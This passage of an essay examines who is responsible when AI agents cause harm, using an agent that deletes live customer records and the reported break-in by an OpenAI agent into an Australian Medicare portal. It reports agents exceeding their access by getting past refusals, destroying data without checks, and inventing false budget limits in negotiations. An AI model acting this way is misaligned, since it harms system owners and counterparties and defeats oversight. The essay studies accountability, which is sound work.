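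Fleig-Goldstein could reply that fairness is more than equal shares, since a fair person would let a user with an emergency go first. That is true, but then a fair agent must be able to recognise new reasons, which is different from staying efficient when its limits change. He also ranks systems by the best way to influence them, from clocks, which we must adjust by hand, to people, whom we can persuade. That ranking separates the scheduler from a language model better than his definition does.

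The capacity may not be necessary for commitment either. Imagine a widower who takes the bus to his wife's grave every Sunday. When the route changes, he keeps getting off at the old stop and walks the last two miles, although there is a better connection. He has failed to find the best strategy, but few people would doubt his commitment. Fleig-Goldstein could say that the widower's poor planning is just another limit, and that his persistence despite the longer walk shows a bounded capacity. In that case, commitment requires perseverance and some ability to adapt, but not the best strategy.

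The proposal's classification of failures is probably its most useful part for accountability. A driver's failure to notice a change in the speed limit is excusable if another car was passing him dangerously at the time. If he was upset about work, it is forgivable, but he deserves a ticket. If he was drunk, and does the same twice more, he should lose his licence. The cases differ mainly in whether the driver could reasonably improve. A model that cannot correct an error after someone points it out falls into the third category, and Fleig-Goldstein concludes that it is too incompetent to blame.

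He accepts that, on this view, no one can be both competent and irredeemably blameworthy, because he interprets a persistent failure to change as a lack of capacity. This has the same weakness as Dennett's similar remark about people who knowingly do wrong, since a man who could stop driving drunk is still to blame however long he refuses. To tell him apart from a man who cannot stop, we have to know what he understands and can do, as well as how often he fails.

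### The evidence on each ability

| Ability | Evidence for | Evidence against | What these tests do not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Opus 4.1 names about a fifth of planted concepts without false alarms. Changing the sayable part of a state changes what Sonnet 4.5 reports. | Qwen often detects a thought and misnames it. Models judge their own grammar no better than a near-identical model's. Written reasoning often omits hints. | Access to ordinary beliefs, such as the assumption about the folder, and to the reasons for them |
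| Noticing | Sonnet 4.5 registers a dangerous dose unprompted and corrects most false statements placed in its answers. | Opus 4.1 rarely notices planted concepts without an explanation of the experiment. Sonnet 4.5 does not act on conflicts with its own preferences. | Whether an agent stops to check an assumption of its own before a costly action |
| Revision | GPT-4 rejects a false correction to simple arithmetic. | GPT-3 often accepted it. Some image generators apologise and repeat the error. | How much more often a good argument changes a model's answer than insistence or a bad argument does |
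| Retention | Training Haiku 4.5 to voice principles improves its behaviour when nobody asks about them. | With fixed parameters and no stored memory, a correction ends with the conversation. | Whether a model applies a correction to new cases because of the reason behind it |

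## Who is held to account when an artificial agent errs

Nobody has shown that a current AI system can reflect on its beliefs and goals well enough to deserve blame. But the firm in the database example has lost its customer records and will want somebody to answer for that. The agent itself is one candidate, because some philosophers think accountability does not require a mind.

### Accountability without a mind

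In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that something can do good or evil without having free will, mental states or responsibility. To count as an agent, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

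The database agent is interactive because it reads a folder's name and responds with a command. It is autonomous because it continues to the next step without a new instruction. It is adaptable if a correction it saves on one job changes how it treats folders on the next.

Whether the agent is adaptable also depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to consider. An employee who sees only the agent's commands will see its rules change after a correction. An engineer who can inspect the saved note and the program that reads it may see one fixed rule applied to a longer text. It would be odd if the agent were accountable to the employee but not to the engineer. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the right level depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and that the employee needs to know how the agent behaves rather than how its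 code works.

Floridi and Sanders's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" defines an agent as morally good if all of its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that the agent deletes no live records without a backup, a single such deletion makes it evil. "Evil" seems far too strong a word for a mistaken deletion, but the threshold applies only to what the agent does, whatever its reasons.

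Their claim is less radical than it sounds, because they use "accountable" in a narrow sense. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, whereas responsibility also involves its intentions and understanding. Few would deny that the agent was the source of the deletion. The sanctions they propose are more contentious. People could monitor and modify a harmful artificial agent, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup.

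### Repair and blame

One objection is that these sanctions are only repairs. A technician who recalibrates a thermometer or throws it away is not punishing or condemning it. In Strawson's terms, Floridi and Sanders take the objective attitude to the agent, treating it as something to manage or train.

One possible reply, which Schlick might have given, is that blame is also a way of changing future conduct. If retraining the agent has the same effect as reprimanding a human assistant, it serves the same purpose, and it may work better.

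This is true of one purpose of blame, but a reprimand also gives the assistant a reason he can dispute, for instance by pointing out that nobody had told him to look for notes. Retraining need not give the agent a chance to object. Deleting the agent cannot improve its conduct, and it will deter other agents only if they learn about it and want to avoid being deleted.

The three sanctions seem sensible safety measures, like recalling a car with faulty brakes. Addressing criticism to the agent as well as its engineers would make sense if the agent could revise its assumptions for good reasons and retain the correction.

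### The comparison with corporations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems with corporations. People hold a corporation itself responsible for what it does, not just its employees, even though it has no brain of its own. List argues that AI systems could also qualify as responsible agents. To qualify, roughly, a system must be able to make moral judgments about its options, have the information it needs to make them, and control which option it takes.

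The comparison shows that an agent can be responsible without being human. But a corporation has people who can understand a complaint. If a regulator writes to a bank about its treatment of customers, a director can read the letter, see why the treatment was unfair, and persuade the board to change it. The database agent has no such people, so it would have to understand the complaint itself. List can accept this, since he claims only that some artificial systems might meet the conditions.

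A corporation also has money to compensate people. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. The second option is available now. The firm could refuse the agent access to live data until its maker had arranged insurance.

Making the agent a legal person would not automatically provide this money. *The Phantom Agent*, by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay, notes that AI systems can already run limited liability companies under the laws of several US states. If the owners left such a company with almost no assets, the firm could win its case against the company and recover very little. Gervais and Nay also worry that personhood would shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control.

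### The responsibility gap

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that this can happen, and called the result a responsibility gap. His argument is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
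2. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can always predict and control what it does.
3. So neither are responsible for everything it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

Most philosophers still accept the fourth step. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a majority view that AI systems cannot bear responsibility because they lack freedom, higher-level intentionality and the ability to act for reasons.

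The first step is much weaker, because people can be at fault for an event they could not have predicted in detail. Suppose the maker knows that one job in 1,000 destroys valuable data, with an average loss of £5,000, so the expected loss is £5 per job. A prompt that asked an employee to confirm each permanent deletion would prevent nine in ten of these losses, saving £4.50 per job. If the employee earns £36 an hour and takes ten seconds to answer, the prompt costs 10p. A maker that left it out would be careless, even though nobody could have predicted which firm would lose its records.

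Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to handle new technology. The confirmation prompt supports him in many cases. But suppose the maker and the firm had both taken every reasonable precaution and the agent still deleted the records. A human assistant who made the same mistake might have been at fault, so replacing him with a program removes someone who could deserve blame. John Danaher called a similar problem a "retribution gap" in 2016, since people may want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it. This gap remains even if insurance compensates the firm, because compensation doesn't make anyone culpable, but it is much narrower than the one Matthias described.

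Makers and users can also fill part of the gap in advance by assigning people responsibility for particular tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this responsibility for a future task from responsibility for a past fault. If the firm gives one employee the job of approving permanent deletions, and she approves one without looking, she is at fault just as she would be for neglecting any other duty.

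That works only if she can do the job. Buddeberg says such a person must understand the system's proposal, be reasonably familiar with how the system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time. Someone who has to approve 400 deletions in a morning has too little time to review them properly, and is there mainly to take the blame. If nobody can understand why the agent proposed a deletion, she cannot justify the proposal and can only explain why the firm uses the agent.

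### Estimating intention from behaviour

The maker's accountability also depends on whether the agent was working towards the harm or caused it by accident. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, suggest that makers should face a higher standard when their agents harm intentionally than when they harm through negligence or accident. The paper uses "intention" to mean only a state of the world that the agent plans towards, so the agent need not be able to think about its plan.

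Their method starts with a model of the situation, which lists its possible states, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. From this, a program calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of the harmful outcome that any available way of acting would produce. If the agent's own way of acting produces it with probability p, the agent's intention quotient is

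(p − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

A quotient of 0 means the agent made the outcome as unlikely as it could, and 1 means it made the outcome as likely as it could. The agent's scope of agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities it could have given the outcome. If the scope is small, the agent had little influence and we can learn very little from its quotient.

Suppose the most careful way of clearing the disk has a 0.02 probability of losing the live records, because something else might go wrong, while the most destructive way has a probability of 0.92. In repeated runs, the agent loses them 74 per cent of the time. Its scope of agency is 0.90, and its quotient is

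(0.74 − 0.02) ÷ 0.90 = 0.80.

In their own example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of at least 0.5. They counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. By those standards, there is evidence that the agent was trying to lose the customer records.

That conclusion is clearly wrong if the agent took the folder for a test copy. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show what the agent believes, and partly for this reason, they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. The measure also cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. An agent whose only goal was to free up space might delete everything it could, and would score highly for destroying records that had nothing to do with that goal.

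When one scenario gives too little evidence, varying it can help. In the researchers' example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, so the evidence was inconclusive. The researchers then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, the car's quotient averaged 0.86 and its scope 0.52, which counted as evidence that it was trying to hit the pedestrian. A car with a different program scored 0.14, and the evidence on a third was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a score of 0.53.

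One could also rename the folder "live customers". If the agent then loses the records in only 11 per cent of runs, and the highest and lowest probabilities stay the same, its quotient falls from 0.80 to 0.10. The average of the two quotients, 0.45, is inconclusive, but the drop suggests that the agent relied on the folder's name and was not trying to destroy whatever was inside.

The result also depends on which alternatives the investigators count. For the car, they excluded ways of driving that would stop it with no pedestrian within 15 metres. For the database agent, they might exclude reading every note or querying every deletion as too slow. If that raised the lowest probability to 0.50, the scope would fall to 0.42 and they would no longer find intention. So someone has to decide how much caution is reasonable before anyone can calculate the quotient, and Toribio's account requires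 much the same judgment. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, recommends the measure for finding out who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. The measure could provide evidence for such an inquiry, which would still need a standard of care.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind, because the law already does something similar with people and companies. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested he meant it. Courts also convict corporations by combining what several employees knew. In tort law, someone who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause harm can count as intending the harm, even if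 they do not want it.

Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. They distinguish three matters that people often confuse: status (who is a legal person with rights and duties), attribution (whose intentions and actions count for a particular legal rule), and governance (arrangements such as regulation and insurance). A court can attribute intent based on an AI system's conduct without changing the system's legal status, and the people or companies behind the system are then liable.

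They list five factors that would support treating an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- It chooses its own means or starts actions without direct human control.
- It keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
- Its design leads people to rely on it.
- Nobody can adequately explain its behaviour.
- Someone has put it to work in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay tested the first two in two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working server while files, permissions and settings failed. It sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. In 100 negotiations over a software licence, two agents always reached agreement, and they regularly invented budget limits that nobody had given them. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, did most of the design and running of the experiments and was the first to evaluate the results, so it would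 be good for independent researchers to repeat them. The server result is also less striking than it seems, because an agent with only one goal in its instructions has little else to switch to.

Attributing intent could be useful in cases like the invented budgets. Suppose a firm's agent tells a supplier that the firm cannot pay more than £50,000, although there is no such limit. The firm might say that nobody meant to deceive the supplier, because no employee knew about the statement. Gervais and Nay would attribute the agent's conduct to the firm, much as courts hold an employer liable for false statements that an employee makes on its behalf.

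The last two factors have less to do with intent. A medical program does not act more intentionally because its patients are vulnerable or its workings are obscure. These are good reasons to make its maker take more care or explain what happened, but a court could do that without mentioning intent. Gervais and Nay would probably say that they use "intent" to cover these factors too, but that usage may mislead a jury.

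Gervais and Nay do not want to extend criminal guilt to AI systems, which they say nobody can punish in a morally meaningful way. They suggest asking instead whether the people who released a system were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. A company that deliberately avoided testing its agent could not plead ignorance. Animal law offers a partial precedent, since it makes owners liable for animals they know to be dangerous without deciding what the animals intended. Gervais and Nay think the case for holding people responsible is stronger with AI, because people design its objectives.

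### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the firm's customers sued it there, it could not escape liability by saying that the agent had made its own decision.

However, the law does not make the firm liable for everything the agent does. The customers would still have to prove their case, and the firm could argue that something else caused the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that others were partly to blame. This leaves room for a version of Matthias's argument, because even though the firm may not blame the agent, it may argue that it had no way of expecting what happened. The court must then decide how much the firm should have expected.

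Courts in the United States have begun to treat some AI systems as products whose design can be defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy sued over a chatbot he had become deeply attached to before he took his own life. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case at an early stage, letting the claims proceed without deciding whether the company was liable. As Gervais and Nay describe it, the court asked whether the design created an unreasonable risk and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

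In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help the firm, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The firm would have to rely mainly on its contract with the maker and on national law.

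### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was for internal use, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. On the Medicare site, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

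OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

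He was attributing a goal to the agent, which is understandable because the agent changed its method when the first one failed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Both descriptions can be true. The agent may have planned, in the thin sense that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use, to get past the block to find the figures, even though nobody at OpenAI planned it. The company's statement might therefore be a defence against a charge of deliberately hacking the portal, but not against a charge of carelessly giving a persistent agent access to the internet.

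Much of the criticism was about what people did afterwards. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. These failures leave no responsibility gap, because people could have sent the warning sooner and passed it on faster.

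It is harder to say how much OpenAI was at fault for the break-in itself. The June break-in came before the more serious attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company had less warning than it had a month later. To judge its fault, one would need to know what its earlier tests had shown about how agents without the usual safeguards behaved when a website refused them.

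In October, an OpenAI executive answered for the breach before a parliamentary inquiry. An executive can explain why the company ran the agent and what the company will change, and can accept criticism on its behalf, even if they did not know about the breach when it happened. The agent could have provided a record of its actions but could not have promised that OpenAI would report the next breach sooner.

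Most recently, the government released the tabled documents on 23 November. A government taskforce is reviewing how agencies handle such incidents. Information Age expects the breach to strengthen the case for the AI safety law that the government may introduce in 2027.

### Dividing responsibility for the deleted records

The positions make different recommendations for the firm that lost its records:

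| Position | The agent | Its maker | The firm and its employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Modify it, isolate it or delete it | Build agents that stay within set limits | Report the deletion and watch for others |
| List | Hold it responsible only if it can make moral judgments and has enough information and control | Agree to cover losses before selling it for high-stakes work | Keep it away from live data until someone accepts liability |
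| Matthias | Do not hold it responsible | Excuse it for what it could not predict or control | Excuse them on the same grounds, but reconsider using such agents |
| Critics of the gap | Correct it | Blame it if it left out a cheap and effective check | Blame them if they ignored an obvious risk |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Test it in altered versions of the job | Apply a stricter standard if the agent was working towards the loss | Keep the records that investigators need to reconstruct the job |
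| Gervais and Nay | Do not blame it, but treat its conduct as intentional where a legal rule calls for this | Hold it liable for unsafe design and require it to keep logs | Hold the firm liable for the authority it gave the agent |

The firm should answer to its customers, who entrusted their details to it and had no say in which software it used. How much the firm can fairly recover from the maker depends on facts that cannot be inferred from any of these positions. The maker should bear most of the loss if it shipped the agents without a confirmation prompt, knowing that they sometimes deleted live data, but the firm should bear most of it if there was a prompt and the firm switched it off to save time.

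The employee's request for more disk space was reasonable. He is at fault only if he knew, or should have known, that the agent could reach live data and would not check before deleting it. The colleague who left the note had tried to prevent this mistake, though renaming the folder would have been safer.
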